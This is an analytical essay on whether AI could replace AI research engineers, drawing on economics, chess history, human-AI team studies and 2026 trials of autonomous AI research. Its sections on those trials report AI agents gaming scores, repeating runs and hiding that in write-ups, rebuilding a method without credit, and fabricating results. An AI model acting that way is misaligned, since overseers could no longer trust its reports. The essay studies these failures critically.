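A company also cares what the engineer costs. Suppose the AI alone produces $A$ = 3 units of research per day, and the engineer and the AI together produce $T$ = 4. If the AI costs $500 a day and the engineer costs $2,000, the AI's three units cost about $167 each, and the additional unit from hiring the engineer costs $2,000.

| Value of one unit | Daily gain from the team, after costs | Daily gain from AI alone, after costs |
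|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,500 | $2,500 |
| $2,000 | $5,500 | $5,500 |
| $3,000 | $9,500 | $8,500 |

The company should keep the engineer only if a unit of output is worth more than $2,000. If a unit is worth $1,000, replacing the engineer is profitable even though output falls by a quarter, so AI doesn't always have to match the team's output to replace the engineer.

A high value per unit doesn't guarantee that the company will keep the engineer either, because it could spend the engineer's $2,000 on four more copies of the AI. If each copy produced another three units, the company would have 15 units instead of the team's four. Copies probably don't add up this well, since they may pursue the same ideas or wait for the same chips. But the engineer is the better use of the money only if the four extra copies together add less than the one unit the engineer adds, which is a twelfth of what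 they would produce separately. The engineer could also direct all five copies, and might then add much more than one unit. So the company has to compare what the next $2,000 would add if spent on a person or on AI, given the people and AI it already has.

Scarce computing power matters because every copy of the AI runs on chips. If the company already has all the chips it can get, it can't buy four more copies at any price and can only take chips away from experiments, training or customers. The engineer then has to be worth more than the best of those uses, instead of more than a $500 rental.

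Economists call the underlying idea comparative advantage. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* illustrates it with a master who is better than the apprentice at every task. The apprentice still winds the bobbins, because the master's time is worth more elsewhere. Likewise, even if AI were better than an engineer at everything, a company might still leave some work to the engineer to free up chips for more valuable work.

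Comparative advantage does not determine whether the work pays $2,000 a day. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do all valuable work given enough computing power. People still have jobs, but their wages approach the value of the computing power it would take to reproduce their work. In the cost example, the AI makes three units with $500 worth of chips, so an engineer who adds one unit saves a third of those chips, or $167. For the engineer to be worth $2,000, the full set of chips would have to be worth $6,000 in its best other use, 12 times what the company pays for it. A chip shortage could raise the value that much for a while. But Restrepo assumes that computing power keeps growing without limit, in which case wages stop rising with the economy and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

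Comparative advantage also doesn't reserve any particular task for people. In Restrepo's model, AI eventually does at least part of all work that growth depends on, because the fixed number of people would otherwise limit growth. He suggests scientific research as one example of such work. People can still help with it, but only by adding to what AI already does.

While chips are scarce, AI companies have a further reason to value research engineers, who help decide how to use them. A test that occupies 1,000 chips for a week, at $2 an hour per chip, costs $336,000, as much as the engineer costs in 168 working days. An engineer who prevents one such test from going to waste every 168 working days pays for themselves, even if they do nothing else useful. By the same calculation, an engineer whose choices are slightly worse than the AI's can waste chip time that costs far more than their salary.

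Cost could also keep AI from reaching the team's level. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) modelled employers who choose how accurate to make an AI system. More data and training improve accuracy, but with diminishing returns, so going from good to nearly perfect can cost orders of magnitude more than getting to good. Employers therefore often settle for a less accurate system and leave the remaining work to people. When the researchers applied the model to 420 tasks that involve visual inspection, they found that only about 11% of the work, measured by labour cost, was worth automating for individual firms, mostly by automating part of a task.

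This probably protects research engineers less than most workers. Li and colleagues also found that automation becomes much more attractive when many users share one system, because they split the cost of developing it. An AI company that pays for the last improvements in its model can replace all its engineers with it at once, and also sell it to others.

### Chess, where the person stopped helping

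People can stop adding anything to what AI does alone, as happened in chess. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The following year Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult computers, and teams of people and computers were soon playing in tournaments. In 2005 two amateurs who were good at handling chess software won a tournament that was also open to grandmasters. Computers already played better than people by then, but people could still improve the computers' play.

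Correspondence chess players have days to think about each move and may use computers. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes how he used to win by doing more research than his opponents. In one game, the programs of the time picked a line that won a pawn but led to a certain draw. Edwards found a different move that led to a won endgame, which was too far ahead for the programs to calculate. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a new move he thought of himself and then checked by computer.

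Programs based on neural networks largely ended this. Strong correspondence tournaments now often finish without a win. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with a score of +12, twelve more wins than losses. Edwards won the 32nd with +2, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. In one game of the final, he spent 37 moves manoeuvring until his opponent had to advance a pawn. He considered this plan beyond the programs, but the game still ended in a draw.

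Cotra uses chess as her example of supremacy. A person with a chess program can still draw against another program by copying their own program's suggestions, but the person is then "pure deadweight". Someone who wanted to win as many games as possible for their money would leave the person out.

The draws are weaker evidence than they look, because they come from games between two teams and don't show how a team would do against a program alone. Chess also limits how well anyone can do. A game without mistakes is probably a draw, so once programs hardly make mistakes, nobody can improve on their results. Research has no such obvious limit.

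In 2017 a program playing alone won an open tournament, and the best human-computer team came third. Edwards dates the point when human help stopped being useful in correspondence chess to around 2021. Human help therefore became useless 20 to 24 years after a computer beat the best unaided player in 1997. This supports the replacement argument, since anyone who had expected human help to become worthless in 1997 would have been wrong for about two decades. We can't assume that AI research will take as long. Chess should be easier to automate, because programs get a clear result after every game and can practise against themselves millions of times, but AI is also improving much faster now than chess programs did then.

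### Experiments in which people made AI worse

In many experiments where AI alone did better than people alone, the two together did worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone ($H$), AI alone ($A$) and the two together ($T$).

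On average, the human-AI teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. When people were better than the AI, the teams outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the teams fell short of it by 0.54.

One of the experiments used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks, which makes the contrast easy to see.

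| Task | People alone ($H$) | AI alone ($A$) | Team ($T$) | Most accurate option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | AI alone |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | Team |

At identifying birds, an AI that improved from 73% to 85% accuracy would beat people working alone, but an employer who used it to replace the human-AI team would lose five percentage points. With the hotel reviews, the employer would gain four points by removing the people and using the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI, while people who are bad at it override good advice.

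If this pattern applied to AI research, there would be almost no gap between parity and supremacy. An AI that overtook the unaided engineer would also overtake the team, so the need to beat the team would not protect anyone's job.

In theory $T$ can't be lower than $A$, because an employer can always tell the person to accept the AI's answer. A team that does worse than its AI is badly organised. But if the team does best when the person does nothing, the employer could save the salary by not employing them.

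Most of the AI in these experiments was older than today's chatbots, but *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found much the same pattern for generative AI. Across 420 papers, teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but did worse than the better partner alone by 0.35. There had been some reason to expect newer systems to do better, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the losses in the earlier analysis disappeared when it covered only studies from 2022 and 2023.

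The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results collected. The rest come from experiments that never tested the AI by itself, so they measure uplift but can't show whether the person was needed. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong.

Skilled professionals can also fail to benefit from a good tool. Autor and Manyika (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, describe an experiment with radiologists and an AI tool that read scans better than two-thirds of them. With the tool's predictions, the radiologists did no better on average, and they often overrode its confident predictions and followed its uncertain ones. Autor and Manyika blame the design, since the tool was built to do the radiologist's task and couldn't discuss a disagreement. They argue more generally that a tool built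 to automate a task will also be a poor collaborator if it fails at the task. If so, a better AI tool doesn't always improve the joint performance that a replacement must beat.

Research engineers may still do better than the people in these experiments, partly because an engineer and an AI agent usually divide the work. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and then a person made the final decision. Only three experiments in that analysis assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. In the 2026 analysis, teams that divided the work compared more favorably with the better partner working alone than other teams did, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that those experiments may have differed in other ways.

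People in the experiments also had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed all 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found that in most of the experiments, people weren't told whether their answers were right. Teams tended to beat the better partner in studies where people got this feedback along with the AI's explanations, but tended to do worse where they got explanations without feedback. Research engineers use AI every day and quickly find out whether its code runs. They learn much less about their choice of experiments, because results can take months and nobody tests the ideas they rejected.

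Experiments that compare the team with the better partner also need tasks the AI can finish alone, so they leave out the projects where a person is most necessary. As long as AI gets stuck running AI research alone, its solo performance $A$ is close to zero, and almost any useful help from a person puts the team above $A$.

The experimental results therefore apply better to single decisions within the job than to the whole job. AI sometimes already judges research ideas better than experts do, so an engineer who insists on having the last word when choosing between ideas may lower the quality of the research. The same engineer may still improve it by noticing that a test set has leaked into the training data.

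### When the argument holds and when it fails

A replacement must beat the engineer and the AI together as long as the engineer improves on what the AI does alone, the improvement is worth more than the engineer costs, and the company can't get the same improvement more cheaply with more chips. If any of these conditions fails, the company can gain by replacing the engineer, even if the AI is a very useful tool for the engineer.

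The first condition could fail because the engineer is slow. At Anthropic, agents spend 80% of a session waiting for a person, so an agent that never waited would do five times as much work in the same time. If it could carry on sensibly without the person, the person's replies would have to make the work more than five times as valuable to justify the wait. At present agents often can't carry on sensibly, and an engineer can run several at once, so waiting loses much less work than this calculation suggests. The loss will grow as agents become able to work for longer without help.

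People's skills may also decline as they rely more on AI. Autor and Manyika discuss Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot switched off and left control to a startled crew with little recent practice at flying by hand. They contrast this with head-up displays, which project flight data into the pilot's line of sight and leave the pilot in control. Airlines have found that planes have fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with these displays than when the plane lands itself, so pilots using the displays still outperform full automation at landing. If research engineers no longer write code, $H$ will probably fall, and the Automated Coder milestone could arrive sooner without any improvement in AI. The combined output of engineers and AI could also fall if engineers become worse at spotting the AI's mistakes.

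The bar can also rise with every new model while replacement still gets closer. Whether replacement gets closer depends on how $A$ compares with $T$ as both increase. The table shows two simple cases, one in which the engineer always adds one unit to the AI's output and one in which the engineer always doubles it.

| AI alone ($A$) | Team if the engineer adds one unit | $A$ as a share of $T$ | Team if the engineer doubles output | $A$ as a share of $T$ |
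|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 67% | 4 | 50% |
| 3 | 4 | 75% | 6 | 50% |
| 9 | 10 | 90% | 18 | 50% |

If the engineer adds a fixed amount, the AI reaches Cotra's 75% threshold when $A$ is 3, even though the combined output it is measured against rises as the AI improves. If the engineer doubles the AI's output, the AI never gets past 50%, and the engineer becomes more valuable with every new model.

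An engineer is likely to multiply the AI's output when they do something that the rest of the work depends on and that the AI does badly, such as choosing the research direction. Once AI can do that too, the engineer becomes one more worker among many. The same change happens in Restrepo's model, where people's work and computing power can multiply each other's value until AI can do all the essential work, after which their contributions only add up. The argument that each better tool raises the standard a replacement must meet is therefore strong at first but becomes weak once AI can do all the essential work.

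Measured uplift doesn't show how much the AI would produce alone. If the engineer alone produces $H = 1$ unit, an uplift of 4 is consistent with an AI that produces 3 units alone and an engineer who adds one, and also with an AI that produces 2 and an engineer who doubles them. Without the engineer, the company would lose a quarter of its output in the first case and half in the second. To find out which is true, the company would have to let the AI work alone.

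## How AI performs when it runs a research project alone

A company can test whether AI could replace its research engineers by giving it a whole research project to run. Several groups did this in 2026. The agents did very well when they already had a score to improve, but badly when they had to work out for themselves what would count as a good answer, which research engineers have to do all the time.

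### What a benchmark leaves out

*RE-Bench* is a set of seven AI research problems from METR. For each one, it supplies a starting solution, a machine with one to six powerful chips and a way to score progress. But in the sparse-attention project, the engineer first has to choose the problem, the test and the acceptable loss of accuracy. A high score on RE-Bench shows that an AI can do the work that remains after someone has made these decisions.

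Benchmark designers leave such decisions out because they want to run their tests automatically and often. This restricts them to tidy tasks with a clear end, as Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) explains. OpenAI built GDPval, a benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations, with help from hundreds of experts. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after its release, yet AI's effect on the economy remained small.

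AI does unusually well on tasks that are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by Ryan Greenblatt, explains that AI can write its own tests and keep changing its program until they pass. A bad decision does little harm because the next round of testing exposes it. Greenblatt estimated that in March 2026, AI succeeded half the time at easily checked software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years, provided they needed no new ideas. These tasks were about 20 times as long as those it could manage in METR's standard collection. For randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, he estimated that AI could manage only a half or a third of the METR length. Together these guesses imply that the easily checked software tasks AI can manage are 40 to 60 times as long as the ordinary company tasks it can manage.

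Greenblatt thinks little AI research is of the easy kind. Writing a fast version of an experiment from a precise specification and building a simple internal tool both come close. Most other experiments need either a lot of computing power to check or judgement to design and interpret.

He also tried this himself, after spending an hour or two writing guidance for the AI. On two large software projects, it did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a hard AI research task, it made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. The research task was also easy to check, so ease of checking can't explain the difference. The AI was poor at finding good ideas and choosing among them, and it spent most of its time on small adjustments.

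### Projects with a score to raise

Anthropic gives each new model the same optimisation test. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

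The 52-fold speedup depends on how slow the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a gain in real training. The figure for people covers less than a day's work, so they might do better with more time. The comparison between models is more useful, and it shows that AI improved greatly within a year at a task with a fixed goal.

In another speed contest, the aim is to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that two earlier models improved on their starting code by about 23%, mostly by shortening the training run. Claude Fable broke the record by training on small images first and enlarging them later. Opus, one of the earlier models, had listed this idea as a candidate, but neither earlier model tried it.

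AI has little of the research to design when it optimises code. Anthropic gave it much more to design in a project on *weak-to-strong supervision*, which asks whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that the strong model recovers. For example, if the weak teacher gets 60% on a test and the strong model gets 80% after learning from correct answers, the gap is 20 percentage points. If the strong model gets 70% after learning from the weak teacher instead, it has recovered half the gap.

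Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that two researchers spent seven days on four promising methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the performance gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and recovered 97%. In the example, these results would mean scores of about 65% for the people and 79% for the agents. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, ran the experiments and shared findings in a forum. They worked for a combined 800 hours, at a total cost of about $18,000.

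People still chose the problem and how to score it, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* adds that they gave each agent a deliberately vague starting direction. The agents also had far more time, since two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. A company may not mind the extra hours at $22 an hour per agent, but the result doesn't show that the agents were better researchers hour for hour. It also compares AI working alone with people, but to replace researchers, AI has to beat people who direct AI.

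A more serious problem is that the winning method, found in experiments on small models, did not work cleanly on a model of the size that Anthropic sells. Agents that spend 800 hours raising one number may find something peculiar to the models they are testing. The agents also found unexpected ways to cheat on the score. Anthropic concludes that automated research is already practical where a score can grade the outcome, and that the bottleneck is moving to designing evaluations that agents can't overfit. Someone therefore has to do more of the work of specifying tasks, which benchmarks leave out.

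Anthropic's August 2026 follow-up, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, had better results on this point. Claude worked alone to train models to do better on public tests for faults such as deception and flattery. Its best method against deception still worked on a model 4.5 times as large, and did better than ideas from experienced researchers. Here too, the agents used benchmarks that other people had built.

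### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI also used a scored task, but chose a problem that seemed to need a new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a better way of training a language model. (David Owen also conducted the 2024 interviews with AI researchers.) Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method, invented by humans, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the SDPO paper, and Epoch cut off their internet access.

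Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's figure rises to 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and Sol seems to have copied techniques it already had access to.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. When they got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. If a useless method scores 50 on average and luck typically moves a run by two points, the best of ten runs will score about 53. Both models recognised in their working notes that this would inflate the result, but Sol left the repeats out of its write-up and Fable mentioned them only in passing.

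The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of later models, which should have made the task much easier. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results. Neither fully matched the original, so coming up with the idea isn't the only obstacle.

SDPO is a demanding comparison, though, because it worked well enough to publish, and most human researchers with the same budget would probably have fallen short of it too. A single invention also can't show how AI would do on the many smaller improvements that go into a new model.

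### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with no score to optimize, and had it write its own paper on each. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ too much from what a model for tabular data can handle. For each paper, the agent had six days, $3,000 of Claude usage, rented chips and access to the open web. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version as a conference reviewer would.

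The agents' two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. But the agents did all the engineering, repairing broken machines, running hundreds of experiments and using hundreds of hours of chip time without trouble. Nine of eleven colleagues the researchers polled beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. People stepped in to fix a fault in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable papers.

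The agents also began well, with first hypotheses that resembled those of the human authors. But they tested these on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too early. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no approach of this kind could work, which the human reviewer called "a huge leap". It never changed course, although it had 110 hours left.

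Both agents could ask AI reviewers for criticism. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they finished with more than half of their Claude budget unspent.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the lead researchers are well-known sceptics of runaway AI progress, as they acknowledge. The researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software to check that their setup hadn't caused the agent's mistakes. Sol made most of the same mistakes, except that it used up its $3,000 in just over two days. It also found a real dataset, whereas the earlier agent had relied mostly on artificial ones.

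Papers written by AI look much better when the grader is more lenient. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), an AI reviewer gave 39 papers by Claude Code an average score of 5.45. This falls between the averages for human papers rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59) by ICLR, a leading AI conference. The reviewer barely distinguished the accepted papers from the rejected ones, so the expert grades deserve more weight.

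A larger trial from October 2026, *Into the Unknown*, covers physics, chemistry and other computational sciences rather than AI research. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and for the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15 projects, with no time limit and up to five chances to resume unfinished work. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the check for honesty, most often because the paper didn't match its code.

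Requiring a paper to meet every condition makes agents look worse than they are, because one missing file is enough to fail it. GPT-6 Astra met 84% of the conditions on the research itself. If an agent had an 84% chance of meeting each of 20 independent conditions, only 3% of its papers would pass. But an employer who has to find out which conditions an agent missed still can't leave it unsupervised.

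Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts to see what had gone wrong. In 58 of them, the agent was too easily satisfied with its own work. Fable 5, for instance, planned a set of experiments but left four off the list in the program that launched them. It then checked its progress against the same list, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs complete.

In February 2026, an Epoch AI researcher gave AI agents three tasks from the staff's own work and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each. Claude Code built a working web page for an economic model, but many of its predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article, and after giving it about forty comments, the researcher would still rather have rewritten the article from scratch. ChatGPT Atlas copied the text of an article to a publishing site but made up the footnotes.

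These tools are now old, but newer ones have also fallen short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real Epoch tasks in November, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. Even success on the three February tasks would not have made the researcher redundant. The researcher expected to move on to other work and discover new things that AI couldn't do.

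### What the successful projects had in common

How easily results can be checked explains much of the pattern, and often matters more than how carefully the task is described. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the machines. Claude found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours, a search that would normally have taken two or three days. Nobody had specified a method, but the goal was obvious, and a test run could show whether the crash had stopped.

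The scientists in *Into the Unknown* gave the agents detailed instructions, including every condition for success, and the agents still failed. Many of those conditions concerned whether an analysis was adequate or an explanation convincing, which no program can check in a few seconds. A clear goal seems to help most when the agent can also measure how close it is to reaching that goal.

Greenblatt's research task and the SDPO trial both suggest that AI finds novel work harder even when the results are easy to check. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Muon, a new training algorithm developed by a person, cut the training time by 21%, and AI has helped with several later improvements to the record. In a separate case, an AI system beat the best human version of a piece of chip code by more than 15%. The experts who had set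 the task found its strategy similar to the best human ones "but executed better". *InnoGym* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found on 18 engineering and science tasks that agents sometimes find new approaches, but a lack of robustness limits what they gain from them.

An agent that sometimes reports its work dishonestly is less useful, because someone has to check everything it does. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheats and fabricates research results. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that this kept METR from reliably measuring the length of task the model could complete half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

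The amount of dishonesty varies with the setup. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in their trial, and their agents dropped exciting claims when the evidence contradicted them. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent had been told to double-check their work and caught all five cases. Employers may therefore be able to get more honest results by having AI do more checking. This won't help with mistakes that the checking agent shares, such as Fable's incomplete list of experiments.

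### Research taste

Many of the failures look like poor *research taste*, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. Anthropic tested part of this skill using sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a wrong turn, showed a model only the work up to that point, and asked it what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5's choice was judged better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

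Anthropic then ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move, and the models' suggestions beat the researcher's only about 20% of the time. If both sets are typical of their kind, AI would make the better choice more than half the time only if researchers went wrong more than two-thirds of the time, which seems unlikely for skilled staff.

Hindsight probably exaggerates both results. The judge had the outcome of the person's move, which failed in the first set and worked in the second, but only a guess at how the AI's suggestion would have turned out. Still, the test shows that AI would be useful as a second opinion when a researcher is about to go wrong. An AI working alone would also have to follow its own suggestions at the moments when the person's move worked.

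Greenblatt expects the gap in taste to last for some time. He thinks taste is improving much more slowly than AI's general ability to carry out tasks, and that good taste in one field doesn't carry over well to another. Companies improve AI's coding by letting it attempt enormous numbers of problems and rewarding success, but they can't do this with research projects that need as much computing power as real ones. At the current pace, he expects AI to need at least several more years to use expensive experiments as well as the best human researchers. Anthropic also accepts that more computing power and data might never produce the judgement of a great researcher.

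But Anthropic thinks taste may be one more skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as it learned to explain why a joke is funny. The rise from 51% to 64% took about five months. Fable's record in the image contest came from trying an idea that an earlier model had listed and ignored. The scores in *Into the Unknown* differ a lot between models too:

| Model | Honesty conditions met | Research conditions met |
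|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% |

GPT-6 Astra also did the grading, which may have raised its own score. Many of the research conditions concern diligence, such as keeping a complete record of each run, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better research taste.

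AI might also learn research taste from AI reviewers. In the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers. If those reviewers can tell good research from bad, a company could use their verdicts to train AI. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts.

The two views are easier to reconcile if taste is several skills. AI already proposes sensible hypotheses, and it is getting better at picking the next step within a session. It is much worse at deciding how rigorously to test an idea and when to abandon a whole approach. Kirgis and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether the problem was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to let go of a first conclusion.

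Some progress may not require much research taste. Anthropic argues that most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Greenblatt thinks that very fast engineers with mediocre taste would speed up research a lot, although people would still have to provide ideas and some of the judgement.

Newer models usually do better, so the results so far look more like a skill that AI is acquiring unevenly than a permanent limit. It is much harder to tell how fast AI will acquire the rest. Anthropic's next-step test covers choices that proved right or wrong within a single session. It can take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, so developers have far fewer examples to train on and evaluators have far fewer to measure.

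## Whether higher output per researcher means fewer researchers

As long as AI can't run research projects alone, AI companies will need research engineers, but they may not need as many. If AI lets four engineers do the work of ten, a company with ten engineers could dismiss six. It could also keep all ten and do two and a half times as much research, or hire more because each engineer now gets more done for the same salary.

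### Amodei's remark and Gans's reply

Dario Amodei said at an Anthropic event on financial services in New York on 5 May 2026 that once AI has automated 90% of a job, everyone does the last 10%. He added that this 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, points out that this was much more hopeful than Amodei's earlier warnings that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar work within years.

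Amodei appealed to the Jevons paradox. The British economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in the 19th century that total coal consumption rose as steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for cheaper steam power. In the same way, AI might make legal work so much cheaper that clients would want more lawyers. But Amodei added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause serious disruption. He also said companies can choose between doing the same with less, which leads to layoffs, and doing more with what they have.

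Gans replied with the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents. The lawyer can spend more time on strategy, so the service gets better and cheaper, and clients may buy more of it. If they don't, firms have less legal work and need fewer lawyers. Lawyers as a group keep their jobs only if the extra attention improves the remaining work, as in the O-ring model, and the better, cheaper service attracts enough new demand. "Everyone does the 10%" could be true even if most lawyers lost their jobs, because it describes only the people who still have the job.

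### A rule for the number of researchers

Economists measure how strongly demand responds to price with the *price elasticity of demand*, written $e$ here. At an elasticity of 2, for example, a 1% fall in price leads people to buy about 2% more. In this case, the buyer is an AI company, the product is its own research, and the price is what a given amount of that research costs the company.

Suppose each researcher's output rises by a factor of $U$, and the cost of research falls to $1/U$ of what it was. The company then wants $U^e$ times as much research. Since each researcher produces $U$ times as much, the number of researchers it needs changes by a factor of

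$$\frac{U^{e}}{U} = U^{\,e-1}$$

The table uses 2.5, which is Kwa's central estimate of the uplift at Anthropic, and Amodei's tenfold gain.

| Elasticity $e$ | Amount of research if $U$ = 2.5 | Researchers if $U$ = 2.5 | Researchers if $U$ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 158% | 63% | 32% |
| 1 | 250% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 395% | 158% | 316% |

The number of researchers rises if $e$ is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. The uplift only affects the size of the change, so a company whose researchers become ten times as productive may want more of them or fewer. This rule assumes that salaries stay the same, that AI costs nothing to use, and that research still needs people.

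The elasticity of demand can change over time. Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, studied two centuries of data on American textiles, steel and cars, and found that automation at first created jobs because demand was highly elastic. Productivity gains began to reduce employment only later. Families with one set of clothes will buy a lot more when cloth gets cheaper, but they may not once their wardrobes are full. The first phase can last a long time. Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* shows strong job growth in all three industries over many decades of very rapid productivity growth.

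Bank tellers had a similar history. Cash machines took over much of their work but also made branches cheaper to run, and the job survived for years. But Lichtenberg points out that over two decades, teller employment fell sharply as branch activity shifted. Someone looking only at the early years would have concluded that cash machines were harmless to tellers.

### What sets the elasticity at an AI company

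Competition probably makes an AI company's demand for research quite elastic. Customers can easily switch to a better model, so a company that used its productivity gain to cut staff would risk falling behind rivals that used theirs to do more research. But the same pressure gives companies a reason to do without researchers altogether. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the core of Anthropic's business plan in its stock-market filing is AI that improves its successors, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to build this.

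If a binding agreement limited how much progress companies could make each year, higher output per researcher would instead mean fewer researchers, as in the table's first row. Anthropic says it won't slow down on its own, so for now such a limit is hypothetical.

Demand also depends on how many promising ideas nobody has had time to try. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its researchers now contribute code faster and run more experiments, so they seem to be using at least some of the time saved to do more research. But they presumably try the most promising ideas first. If the remaining ideas are much worse, making experiments easier to run will lead to fewer additional experiments, and $e$ will fall.

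Computing power is a bigger problem for the rule, because AI that makes researchers more productive doesn't make chips cheaper. Suppose half the cost of a typical project is salaries and half is chips. If researchers become 2.5 times as productive, salaries fall from 50% to 20% of the original cost while chips stay at 50%, so the project costs 70% of what it did, rather than 40%. At an elasticity of 1.5, the company would do 1.7 times as much research with 68% as many researchers, whereas the simple rule predicts 158%. The elasticity would have to be about 2.6 for the company to keep all its researchers busy.

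If the company can't get more chips at any price, and every experiment needs as many chips as before, it can't run more experiments than it does now and needs only 40% of its researchers. The second assumption is probably too strict. By Greenblatt's rule, 2.5 times as much research labour on the same chips speeds up research about 1.7 times, since people can design smaller experiments and waste fewer of the large ones.

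AI companies are also buying many more chips. Thezvi quotes a report that Anthropic spent more on computing in the first half of 2026 than the $7.3 billion it spent in all of 2025. More chips allow more experiments, which someone has to design and interpret, so the number of researchers could rise even if $e$ is below 1. In that case, the chips would have caused the growth, and AI's help would still have reduced the number of people needed for each experiment.

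### Tasks that disappear and tasks that appear

The rule treats all researchers as alike, but AI may increase the demand for senior engineers while reducing the demand for junior ones. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo distinguish *displacement*, in which machines take over tasks that people used to do, from *reinstatement*, in which technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines.

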